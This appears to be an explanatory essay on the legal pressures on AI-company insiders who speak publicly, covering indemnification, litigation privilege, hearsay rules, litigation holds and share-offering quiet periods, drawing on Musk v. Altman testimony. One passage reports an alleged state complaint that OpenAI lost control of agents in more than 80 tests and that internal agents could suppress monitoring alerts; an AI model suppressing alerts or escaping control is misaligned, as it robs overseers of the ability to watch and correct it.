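A company's promise to pay its directors' legal costs often covers senior executives and former directors too. Under indemnification, the company covers costs, and sometimes a settlement or judgment, that the individual would otherwise have to pay. Under advancement, it pays the lawyers as the bills arrive, before the case is decided. In return, the person usually promises to repay the money if it turns out that they weren't entitled to it. Delaware law allows both, even for people who are only witnesses. The bills may then go straight to the company, so Sutskever could easily not have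 seen any.

Without these promises, few sensible people would join a board. Suppose Tom, the former director of Ruth's company, receives a subpoena about a vote he lost three years ago. If his lawyer charges $1,000 an hour and spends 40 hours reading old emails, preparing him and sitting through the deposition, Tom owes $40,000 even though nobody has accused him of anything. An ordinary former employee like Ruth may have no such promise, although companies sometimes offer to pay for a witness's lawyer.

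The offer creates a possible conflict of interest. If OpenAI pays Sutskever's lawyer, she may hesitate to give advice that would hurt OpenAI, particularly if she hopes for more work from it. California's ethics rules let a lawyer accept payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed written consent and the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment. A client who is unsure who is paying will find it hard to give informed consent. Some people who read the transcript were surprised that Sutskever, who had billions of dollars in equity, hadn't hired his own lawyer.

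The transcript contains some evidence for the critics. Keeping the value of his stake from the jury would have helped OpenAI, since a very large stake made him look less independent. But it also protected his privacy, and a lawyer he paid himself might well have given the same advice. He testified that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers and that he had found Agnolucci through his girlfriend at the time. Agnolucci also didn't behave like a lawyer taking orders from OpenAI. She objected repeatedly to questions from OpenAI's own lawyer, called some of them a waste of time and once threatened to shut the questioning down because it was "bordering on harassing the witness".

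### What Toner, McCauley and Murati added under oath

Toner had already told the public about ChatGPT, the startup fund and inaccurate safety information. In the parts of her deposition that Heath quotes, she described how Altman treated the board. In April 2023 he emailed the directors saying that Adam D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo should probably leave the board. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to other companies' AI models. The board had recently agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which Quora wasn't doing. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason. She came to think that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had started supervising the company more actively.

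She also testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board and whom Altman expected to return. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. Hurd would have helped supervise Altman, so the donation would have made the board look less independent even if Altman's motives were innocent. She said Altman had also contributed to a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert to the board, generally proposing people with commercial backgrounds instead.

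In her deposition, McCauley confirmed a list of incidents that had contributed to the firing. She counted among Altman's misstatements his claim that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. She also confirmed that he hadn't told the directors that OpenAI had released a test version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review, and that he had falsely claimed she said Toner should obviously leave OpenAI's board. Journalists had already published versions of these stories from unnamed sources. McCauley's testimony was a named director's account under oath, though she mostly answered "yes" to descriptions that the lawyer had worded.

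She also had doubts about Bret Taylor, who joined the board after the firing and later vouched for Altman. She recalled, with some hesitation, that when D'Angelo had earlier interviewed Taylor for a seat, Taylor had mentioned his long connection to Altman as a possible conflict. When asked the same month whether he had any reason to doubt Taylor's independence, Sutskever said no.

The jurors saw parts of McCauley's video on 7 May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also said the directors had heard about a "toxic culture" in which other people at OpenAI copied Altman's dishonesty.

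Murati's testimony may matter most, because she had worked closely with Altman and had said little against him in public. In a recorded deposition that jurors watched on 6 May, she said he told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She said, for example, that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department said a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether that was true, she said it wasn't (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026; Futurism).

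Three witnesses described this incident, but the evidence for what Altman said rests largely on Murati. Sutskever heard about it from her and told Eddy that he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. McCauley said she had seen screenshots, probably the ones Murati had given Sutskever. Murati is a good witness to what Altman said because he said it to her, but the three accounts are weaker evidence than they would be if each witness had heard him.

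Murati's testimony was only partly hostile to Altman. She had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain the firing better, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". An outsider who knew only that she supported his return in 2023 might have concluded that she trusted him.

### Why the witness stand can be safer than an interview

Murati's example can be summarized in one sentence: "Sam told me the lawyers had said the model could skip the safety review, and that wasn't true." Suppose she had said this to a reporter in 2024.

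Altman could have sued her for defamation, but he would probably have lost. As a public figure in the United States, he would have had to prove that the statement was false and that she knew it was false or seriously doubted it. She would still have had to pay for a defence, possibly for years. OpenAI might also have argued that she broke her NDA by revealing how it reviewed an unreleased model. If she was bound by a broad non-disparagement clause, the statement would have breached that too.

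Altman had no case against her over what she said in a deposition, because California's litigation privilege protects statements that witnesses and other participants make in a lawsuit, so long as they have some connection to it. The privilege applies even if the witness dislikes the person she is talking about or the statement is wrong. This leaves some people harmed by false testimony unable to claim damages, but witnesses would say less if they feared being sued. Other American states and England have similar rules. OpenAI also couldn't enforce a promise of silence against her, since she was legally compelled to answer the lawyers' questions. A newspaper that accurately reports what she said in open court is generally protected as well.

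The privilege doesn't allow her to lie. Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison, though prosecutors must show that she knew her answer was false. She also has to answer questions from the other side's lawyers, as Sutskever did, and they may use her earlier statements against her.

The litigation privilege doesn't protect Murati if she repeats her testimony to the press. In *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996), the singer Michael Jackson and his representatives had publicly accused a lawyer for a boy who said Jackson had abused him. They argued that the privilege covered their statements to the press, but a California appeals court disagreed because talking to the press isn't part of a lawsuit. If Murati repeated her testimony on a podcast, OpenAI would struggle to claim it was confidential, but Altman could at least try to sue her for defamation. This is one reason insiders who have testified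 at length will often tell a reporter only that they stand by their testimony.

Seven hours of hostile questions can also be financially safer for someone in Toner's position than twenty minutes with a friendly journalist, if the company pays the legal fees for testimony but not for disputes over interviews.

### The twelve who volunteered

Some insiders tried to inform the court without waiting for a subpoena. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file an amicus brief, a document in which someone who isn't a party to the case offers to help the court. They argued that OpenAI was abandoning the nonprofit mission that had attracted them to the company. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them.

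One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration. In it, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov's job at a competitor is some reason for caution, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI didn't respond directly to the accusation. It said its nonprofit would remain and noted that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic.

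The judge turned the former employees down on 1 May, in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025). She wrote that their brief, which offered mainly facts, "contains factual assertions" and didn't help her with the legal issues. She was deciding whether to dismiss Musk's claims and had to take his allegations as true at that stage, so extra evidence for them would have made no difference.

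The court had earlier accepted a brief from Encode Justice, an advocacy group that also opposed the restructuring. In a forum discussion titled *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, one commenter argued that Encode had offered a view of the public interest, whereas the employees were trying to get around the rules of evidence by putting meetings and promises into a brief, which nobody can cross-examine. Another participant doubted that the two documents were so different, and pointed out that Encode had filed its brief when the judge was considering a preliminary injunction, for which facts and the public interest both count. The timing probably explains much of the difference in outcome, though the judge's wording also supports the first commenter.

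Volunteering also gave the twelve less legal protection than a subpoena would have. The litigation privilege probably covered their brief, because California courts interpret the privilege broadly, but nobody had compelled them to write it. They therefore had to leave out anything their NDAs still covered. For this reason, an insider willing to testify will sometimes ask a lawyer in the case to subpoena her, so she can answer fully and show she had no choice.

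The brief reached the public but didn't influence the case. Newspapers quoted Markov's declaration on the day of the filing, three weeks before the judge refused the brief. Similarly, a former OpenAI executive had publicly explained his resignation in a series of social media posts in May 2024. Musk wanted to show the posts to the nine jurors, but Gonzalez Rogers excluded them as hearsay in her March 2026 order.

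At least one of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, testified before those jurors. Musk's lawyers called her, and she appeared in person on 7 May 2026. Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said that the company had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there, The Mendocino Voice reported. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, and she left because she saw no other job there doing the same work. She told the jury that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work. OpenAI's lawyer then asked whether developing AI required enormous amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to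 achieve the mission". The twelve had made a similar argument about the mission in their brief, but OpenAI's lawyer could not cross-examine them on it there.

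## Why pending lawsuits, investigations and share offerings keep people quiet

Suppose Ruth still works at her company when the investors sue. The company's chief lawyer emails all staff: "Because of pending litigation, please do not discuss this matter with anyone." No judge has ordered this, although the email sounds like a statement of law. Ruth's boss can fire her for ignoring it, and her NDA still applies, but the lawsuit doesn't forbid her to speak.

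### What a court can forbid

American law has no general rule that witnesses must keep quiet while a case is pending. A judge can forbid people to discuss a case in public by issuing a gag order, but the First Amendment makes such orders hard to justify. In the federal courts of the western states, the judge must find that the speech seriously and imminently threatens an interest such as a fair trial, and that milder measures, such as questioning jurors about what they have read, wouldn't work. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for those states, threw out an order that restricted what the organisers of a fan convention in Salt Lake City could post about a trademark lawsuit against them.

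In *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers threatened a gag order but instead accepted promises from Musk, Altman and Brockman to post as little as possible about the trial. Musk had spent the day of jury selection posting about the case on X, where he called OpenAI's chief executive "Scam Altman". The next morning, 28 April 2026, she called him to the bench and told him to restrain himself, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge excoriates Musk for posting about OpenAI case and threatens gag order* (2026). Musk replied that he was answering OpenAI's own public statements. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026) says she asked both sides not to "make things worse outside this courtroom", a request for which she needed no legal basis. Neither report mentions any restriction on the other witnesses, so if Toner or Murati turned down an interview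 that week, they probably had another reason.

Witnesses may face a narrower limit during the trial. Under Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge must send witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify if either side asks, so that they can't adjust their accounts to match. Parties to the case may stay, so Musk, Altman and Brockman could all watch. A company may also keep one representative in the room. Since December 2023 the rule has stated that a judge may forbid excluded witnesses to follow the testimony from elsewhere, which is useful when anyone can listen on YouTube, as in Oakland. The rule limits what a witness hears before she testifies. It doesn't stop her from telling a reporter what she saw at work, but she may undermine the judge's order if she describes her testimony before a colleague has given his, so most lawyers would tell her to wait.

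Lawyers have less freedom to speak than their clients. California's ethics rules bar a lawyer in a case from making public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice it. Lawyers may still describe the claims, repeat what is in public records and respond to damaging publicity that someone else started.

In England, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 applies to everyone, including witnesses, and forbids publications that create a substantial risk of serious prejudice to active proceedings. But English civil cases rarely have juries, and the courts assume that judges can ignore what they read in a newspaper, so a researcher in London seldom risks contempt by discussing a commercial lawsuit.

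### Why companies watch current staff most closely

The company's lawyer had a good reason to send that email. Judges normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that it is true. But Rule 801(d)(2)(D) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a company's opponent use an employee's statement against the company if she made it while she worked there and it concerned a matter within her job. The rule applies even if the company didn't give her permission to speak, and most courts don't require her to have seen the events herself.

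Suppose Ruth texts her brother on Friday, "We left the log failures out of the safety report." The investors can show the jury that text as evidence that the company left them out, without calling Ruth as a witness. If she resigns that evening and sends the same text on Saturday, they normally can't use it that way. They would have to call her to testify, and the company could cross-examine her. A text from the catering manager on Friday would also be hearsay, because safety reports aren't part of his job. Only the company's opponents can use the rule, so if Ruth had written "Our testing is superb", the company couldn't offer that as proof of good testing.

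The company can still argue that Ruth was wrong, but jurors may well believe a casual message from someone who was there over a careful denial from a company being sued.

The former OpenAI executive whose resignation posts Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay had already left the company when he wrote them. If he had posted the same complaints before leaving, Musk's lawyers would have had a much better argument for showing them to the jury. Jacob Coxon had also quit Anthropic before he declared that "Neither company is acting responsibly", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. But Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed him, still leads alignment science at Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him as saying that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. If someone sued Anthropic in federal court over its safety promises, they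 could probably use Hubinger's remark against the company, because he works there and the dangers of AI are part of his job. They probably couldn't use Coxon's harsher remark, because he had already left. Hubinger spoke anyway, and neither he nor Anthropic has said that the company objected.

This reason for watching current staff is weaker in California's state courts. The state's evidence code admits statements by people the company authorised to speak for it, which in practice usually means senior managers, so Ruth's text would probably be inadmissible unless another exception applied. But a company rarely knows in advance which court will hear a case, so a cautious lawyer writes instructions with the federal rule in mind.

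The American Bar Association's model ethics rules let a company's lawyer ask current employees not to volunteer information to the other side, but generally don't allow the same request to former employees. California hasn't adopted that provision.

A former employee who cites a pending case is therefore usually thinking about her own legal position. If she may have to testify, her lawyer will probably tell her to say nothing before then, because the other side can quote her interviews back at her. She can ignore that advice, whereas Ruth would risk losing her job if she ignored her employer's instruction.

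### California's suit and the federal inquiry

OpenAI's staff have had more reason to be careful about what they say since autumn 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served the company with an investigative subpoena on the 30th, which under California law lets him demand documents and testimony before any lawsuit exists. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He calls the Hugging Face break-in "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

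The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, employees who dealt with any of the undisclosed incidents are possible witnesses in a case about what the company hid. An employee who confirmed the figure to a reporter could breach an NDA, even though the figure is already public, and the state's lawyers would want to know who had spoken.

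Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. Eighty violations would cost the two defendants at most $400,000 together, but California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for the way it marketed pelvic mesh implants. An internal message showing that OpenAI knew a widely repeated safety claim was false could therefore be very expensive.

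The complaint also uses material that OpenAI published voluntarily. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company lawyer who reads this will probably want to review the next research report more closely before it comes out. But the gap between 80 and 27 incidents is also part of the case, so publishing less would carry its own legal risk.

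OpenAI still comments through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also described what the company had done since the break-in. A company in litigation usually keeps commenting through one or two people whose words its lawyers can check, and tells everyone else to forward reporters' calls to them.

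The Federal Trade Commission, which is looking into both Anthropic and OpenAI, normally keeps its investigations confidential. But a company or employee who receives a demand for documents may normally say so in public, because the confidentiality binds the agency's officials.

A company under investigation may ask its employees to send reporters to its press office, but the investigation doesn't give it power over what they tell the government. Threatening an employee to keep them from giving evidence to federal investigators is a serious crime.

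There is some evidence that a determined insider will speak anyway. When Nolan wrote on 5 October about the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, none of them had commented publicly on the dismissals. They published their letter three days later, while both the state and federal investigations were open. They no longer had jobs at OpenAI to lose, and they were answering an accusation against themselves. A colleague who still works there and faces no accusation has much less reason to take the risk.

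### What people may no longer delete

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep documents that might be relevant. Its lawyers usually send staff a "litigation hold", an instruction not to delete them. If a company in federal court loses messages it should have kept, and the judge finds that it meant to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell jurors they can assume the messages were unfavourable to the company. This happened to Google in 2023, in a lawsuit over its app store. The company had let employees' internal chats disappear after 24 hours, even though it knew about the litigation.

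Individuals can face more serious penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. If Ruth deletes her Signal chats about the logging test because she has heard that the Federal Trade Commission is asking about it, she may have committed a crime. A colleague who deleted similar chats a year earlier to free up space on his phone did nothing wrong.

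A litigation hold requires staff to keep relevant messages and documents, so a message written in anger will still exist when a lawyer asks for it two years later, as Brockman's private journal did. The hold doesn't forbid anyone to speak, but because of it lawyers often advise staff not to write anything they wouldn't want read aloud in court. Employees who follow this advice may raise their doubts about a launch by phone, or not at all, which leaves less for the other side to find and less for colleagues who weren't on the call to read.

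### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Messages can also become public through the people who received them. In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, NBC News reported that October. They included the Future of Life Institute, the small watchdog group The Midas Project, and Encode, which had filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring.

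Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the company had asked him for everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and former employees. Both men said Musk didn't fund their organisations, and they saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate critics. Johnston said insurers afterwards refused to cover his group.

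Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in a lawsuit, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding it and whether Musk was involved. The question had some basis. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million years earlier, and if he was secretly coordinating a campaign against a competitor, that might have been relevant to OpenAI's defence. But OpenAI could have answered it by requesting documents about funding and contacts with Musk. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages with legislators about a state AI safety bill.

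Someone who receives a subpoena for documents can object in writing, and the side that wants the documents must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Calvin said that Encode objected and OpenAI never pursued the matter, so the subpoenas may have produced very little evidence. But any former employee who had spoken privately to one of these groups could see from the subpoenas that OpenAI was interested in the conversation. A journalist can often resist a demand to name a source. Advocacy groups can sometimes argue that disclosure would interfere with their members' freedom of association, but a source can't count on that argument succeeding.

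Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas publicly while the lawsuit was pending. He wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He kept his job and testified for OpenAI the following spring. His case suggests that a senior and trusted employee could criticise his company's conduct in a lawsuit without being punished, though he clearly wasn't sure of that when he wrote the post.

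### The quiet period and Anthropic's share offering

When a company sells shares to the public, US securities law also restricts what it can say publicly during the "quiet period" around the offering. The restrictions are meant to make investors rely on the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks, rather than on publicity.

Anthropic (2026) publicly filed its registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, on 26 October. Before such a filing, a company generally may not offer its shares, although it can gauge large investors' interest. After the filing, it may make offers in conversation, but written offers must normally take the form of a prospectus until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, lets the sale go ahead. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).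 Dealers must make the prospectus available for 25 days after trading begins, and companies usually remain careful about what they say until that period ends, which for Anthropic is around mid-December.

The law defines an "offer" so broadly that an interview in which a chief executive praises the company's growth can count as one, even if nobody mentions shares. After an illegal offer, the SEC may delay the sale, and buyers have up to a year to demand their money back. When Google was preparing to go public in 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with its founders, and the company had to add the interview's text to its prospectus.

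#### Whom it binds

The quiet period restricts the company, the people who speak for it and the banks that sell the shares. Under several of the SEC's rules, a statement counts as the company's own if the company or its representative authorised or approved it. If Ruth writes on her personal account that her company's product is dangerous, nobody has approved the post, and she is unlikely to be trying to sell shares. Unconnected outsiders can say what they like. For example, the broker Needham recommended buying Anthropic's shares on the day they started trading.

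A company preparing a share offering can continue much of its ordinary communication. Under Rule 135, it may announce the planned offering if it gives little more than the basic facts. Anthropic cited this rule when it announced a confidential draft filing in June 2026. A company may also keep releasing the kind of factual information it regularly gives to customers. For example, it could normally publish instructions for using a new model, but not a prediction of next year's revenue.

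#### What Anthropic's people went on saying

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, spoke at a conference days after the company filed confidentially to go public. She said that companies developing the most advanced AI would need more capital and that the public market suited this well. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* reports that she declined to say whether Anthropic was racing to be the first AI company to go public. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a post on a personal finance blog, had wrongly predicted that almost nothing people read about Anthropic before its listing would come from the company.

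In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. Hubinger's remark and a spokesperson's reply to Coxon also came that month, before the public filing. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei published a second essay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training Anthropic's next model. The company wanted the time mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, but he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so an investor might well care about it.

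He told everyone at once, which matters for a listed company because a rule called Regulation FD forbids its senior officials from giving important news to investors privately before the public gets it. The rule does not restrict public warnings about safety.

No published document or report shows that Anthropic told its staff to stop discussing safety because of its share offering. The reported restrictions applied to its bankers. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic limited the banks to teams of four and barred those bankers from working for OpenAI for six months. Companies about to list often warn employees about talking to the press, but that doesn't show what Anthropic told its staff.

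#### Shares and the prospectus

Employees also have money at stake. Dina reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee with $3 million in shares who sold the full 10% would still have held $2.7 million, and would have lost $27,000 for each 1% fall in the price. A single critical post will seldom move the share price of a company that large, but she may not want to take the risk.

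The prospectus can also reveal information the company would rather not discuss. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety might lead to "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a prospectus is misleading because it leaves out an important fact, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Suppose Ruth's company goes public with a prospectus that describes its models' activity logs as reliable. Its lawyers ought to have asked her about the 6 runs in 200 before filing it. If they didn't, and she mentions the runs in public a month later, she may give investors the basis for a lawsuit.

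## How earlier statements are used against a witness

Suppose the investors do sue, and Ruth has to testify. By then she may have described the same events in an interview, in texts to her brother and in her exit meeting. Lawyers on both sides will look for differences between each of those accounts and her testimony.

### What counts as an inconsistency

Judges usually let a lawyer confront a witness with an earlier statement that points to a different conclusion from her testimony, even if both could be true. California's courts ask whether the earlier statement is inconsistent in effect, according to the California Guide to Criminal Evidence's *Exception—Prior inconsistent statement*, and evasive testimony can be enough. In a 1971 case, a witness had said at a preliminary hearing that the defendant supplied him with marijuana. At trial he deliberately dodged questions about how he got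 it, and the court treated this as an implied denial.

An inconsistent statement is a lie only if the speaker believed it was false when she made it. If Ruth told a friend in March that 8 of the 200 runs went wrong and tells the jury it was 6, she may have misremembered on either occasion.

A witness's statements can also conflict because the witness changed their mind. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Altman that they didn't trust the judgments he had made during talks over OpenAI's structure, and they asked whether building artificial general intelligence was really his main motivation. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo, Musk's lawyer, showed the message to the jury. Brockman was still running OpenAI with Altman almost nine years later. If Brockman says today that he trusts Altman, the old message could still have been honest, because the two statements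 describe his opinion at different times.

Some differences come from how people record speech. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his answer as "I believe so", while The Mendocino Voice reports it as "I think so". An insider whose only record of an interview is the journalist's article may have to defend wording she never used.

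### How a lawyer impeaches a witness

A cross-examiner usually starts by getting the witness to repeat her testimony, so that she can't later say he misunderstood it. He then asks when she made the earlier statement and whether her memory was fresher at the time, before reading it out. Many lawyers don't ask why the two versions differ, because she might have a good answer. The side that wants the jury to believe her can ask when its turn comes.

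Rule 613 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies to this exchange. The lawyer doesn't have to show Ruth the earlier statement before asking about it, though he must show it to the opposing lawyer on request. If he wants to prove the statement with outside evidence, such as the recording, Ruth must normally have a chance to explain or deny it first. The American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* explains that this order dates from December 2024. Before then, a lawyer could play the recording and leave Ruth's explanation until later, when jurors might already have made up their minds.

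Judges can also exclude evidence of a contradiction under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A judge would probably not let the company spend an hour proving that Ruth once gave the wrong date for an office party.

Other people's accusations differ from a witness's own earlier statements. When Molo tried to bring up The New Yorker's profile of Altman, much of which is about Altman's honesty, the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. Molo was able to ask whether people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, and Altman said he had heard people say that.

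### The change to the hearsay rule

Until December 2026, a lawyer in federal court could use any inconsistent earlier statement to attack a witness's credibility, but Rule 801(d)(1)(A) allowed the statement as proof of the facts only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, at a trial, hearing or other proceeding or in a deposition. If she had made it in an interview, it was hearsay when offered as proof of the facts. If a lawyer asked, the judge would tell jurors that they could use the interview to decide whether to believe the witness but not as proof of the facts, a distinction jurors found hard to follow.

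The new text no longer requires the earlier statement to have been made under oath. The statement can now serve as proof if it is inconsistent with the witness's testimony and the other side can cross-examine her about it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) gives the committee's main reason. Hearsay is distrusted because nobody can question the person who said it, but a witness on the stand can be questioned, and jurors can watch her explain the difference.

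The drafters of the federal rules in the 1970s wanted to admit all inconsistent statements by witnesses, but Congress thought this departed too far from tradition and allowed only a narrow category, according to *Prior Inconsistent Statements*, a chapter in an evidence textbook. That category mostly helped prosecutors, whose witnesses often testify to a grand jury before trial.

The committee approved the change by 8 votes to 1, and most of the eight public comments supported it. Colin Miller, a law professor, objected that a court could convict someone solely on a statement the witness no longer stands by. The committee replied in its note that the rule governs what evidence jurors may consider, not whether that evidence is enough to win. Miller's objection is much stronger in a criminal trial than in the commercial lawsuits AI insiders usually face. A law firm objected that some of the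 earlier statements would be deepfakes, recordings fabricated with AI. That is a real danger for anyone with hours of podcasts online, but a fake recording could hurt a witness just as badly before the change, when jurors could use it only to judge her credibility. Another commenter wanted judges to check whether a lawyer had taken the statement out of context, but the committee didn't add this to the rule.

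The amendment took effect on 1 December 2026. The Supreme Court adopted it on 8 April, and Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent the order to Congress. Such an order takes effect on its stated date unless Congress passes a law to stop it, and there is no sign of one. In late November, *Changes to Bankruptcy Rules, Fees, Chapter 13 Eligibility* (Rouzer, 2026) still listed 1 December as the effective date for the bankruptcy amendments that the Court had also adopted on 8 April.

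The new text covers every case that begins after 1 December, and pending cases "insofar as just and practicable". Under 28 U.S.C. § 2074, a judge can keep the old rule in a pending case if the new one would be unworkable or unfair. A judge might do that for a trial half finished on that date. There seems to be less reason to do so for the trial of Musk's companies against OpenAI in Fort Worth, which doesn't start until March 2027. The verdict in Oakland is unaffected, because the judge there applied the rule in force at the time.

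### A podcast under the old rule and the new one

Suppose Ruth's company told investors that every model completes a break-in test before release. The test measures whether the model can hack into other computers. After leaving the company, Ruth says on a podcast, "They skipped the break-in test on that model." Two years later, she testifies in federal court that the company shortened the test from ten days to two. Her testimony helps the investors less than her podcast statement did, because the company can say that the model still completed a test.

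Under the old rule, the investors' lawyer could play the podcast, even if his side had called Ruth as a witness. But the judge would have instructed the jurors to use it only in deciding whether to believe her testimony. Even a juror who believed the podcast over her testimony could not have concluded from it that the company skipped the test. If the investors had no other evidence of this, the judge could have rejected that part of their claim without letting the jury decide it.

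The new rule lets the juror believe what Ruth said on the podcast. The investors' lawyer can tell the jury that Ruth spoke more freely before she had to face the company's lawyers. The company's lawyer can reply that people exaggerate on podcasts. Jurors may believe either lawyer, or decide not to trust Ruth at all.

The podcast still doesn't count as proof if Ruth never testifies. It may also not count if she was only repeating what a colleague had told her, because the colleague's remark is separate hearsay. If she had still worked at the company when she recorded it, the investors could probably have used it under the older rule on statements by a company's employees, whatever she said in court.

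In California's state courts, the podcast could have served as proof all along. Since 1967, section 1235 of the state's Evidence Code has allowed a witness's inconsistent statements to be used as proof, whether or not they were made under oath. A related section normally requires that the witness have a chance to explain or deny the statement, or remain available to be called back.

| | Federal courts before December 2026 | Federal courts now | California state courts |
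|---|---|---|---|
| Can the podcast damage Ruth's credibility? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it prove that the company skipped the test? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could it prove this if she had said it in a deposition instead? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the podcast prove it if she never testifies? | Normally no | Normally no | Normally no |

The California rule will matter in the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI because the case is in state court. If an ordinary employee testifies there and contradicts one of her old text messages, the state's lawyers can offer the message as proof under section 1235, even if they couldn't have used it against OpenAI without her testimony.

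The federal change makes little difference to most insiders. Jurors could already hear the podcast, and many probably ignored the instruction about how to use it. The change also affects companies more than witnesses. If the jury believes Ruth's podcast, her old company might lose money, but she won't, because she isn't being sued. The amendment also changes little for the depositions of Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever, because the old rule already allowed those as proof if they later testified differently. It does apply to interviews such as Toner's May 2024 podcast, if she testifies differently in a new case.

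### Altman's answer to the Senate

The most important earlier statement in the Oakland trial was one Altman made three years before, on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee about how to regulate AI. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked him who might be qualified to run a new regulator, and then whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI," according to the transcript published that day (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

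On 12 May 2026 Molo challenged that answer in front of the jury. Altman had told the senators that he had no equity, but hadn't mentioned an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. In court, he confirmed that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran when he co-founded OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reports that he has repeatedly said he doesn't currently have a direct stake. Neither Bloomberg Government nor The Mendocino Voice reports a fuller explanation of why he didn't mention the indirect stake in 2023.

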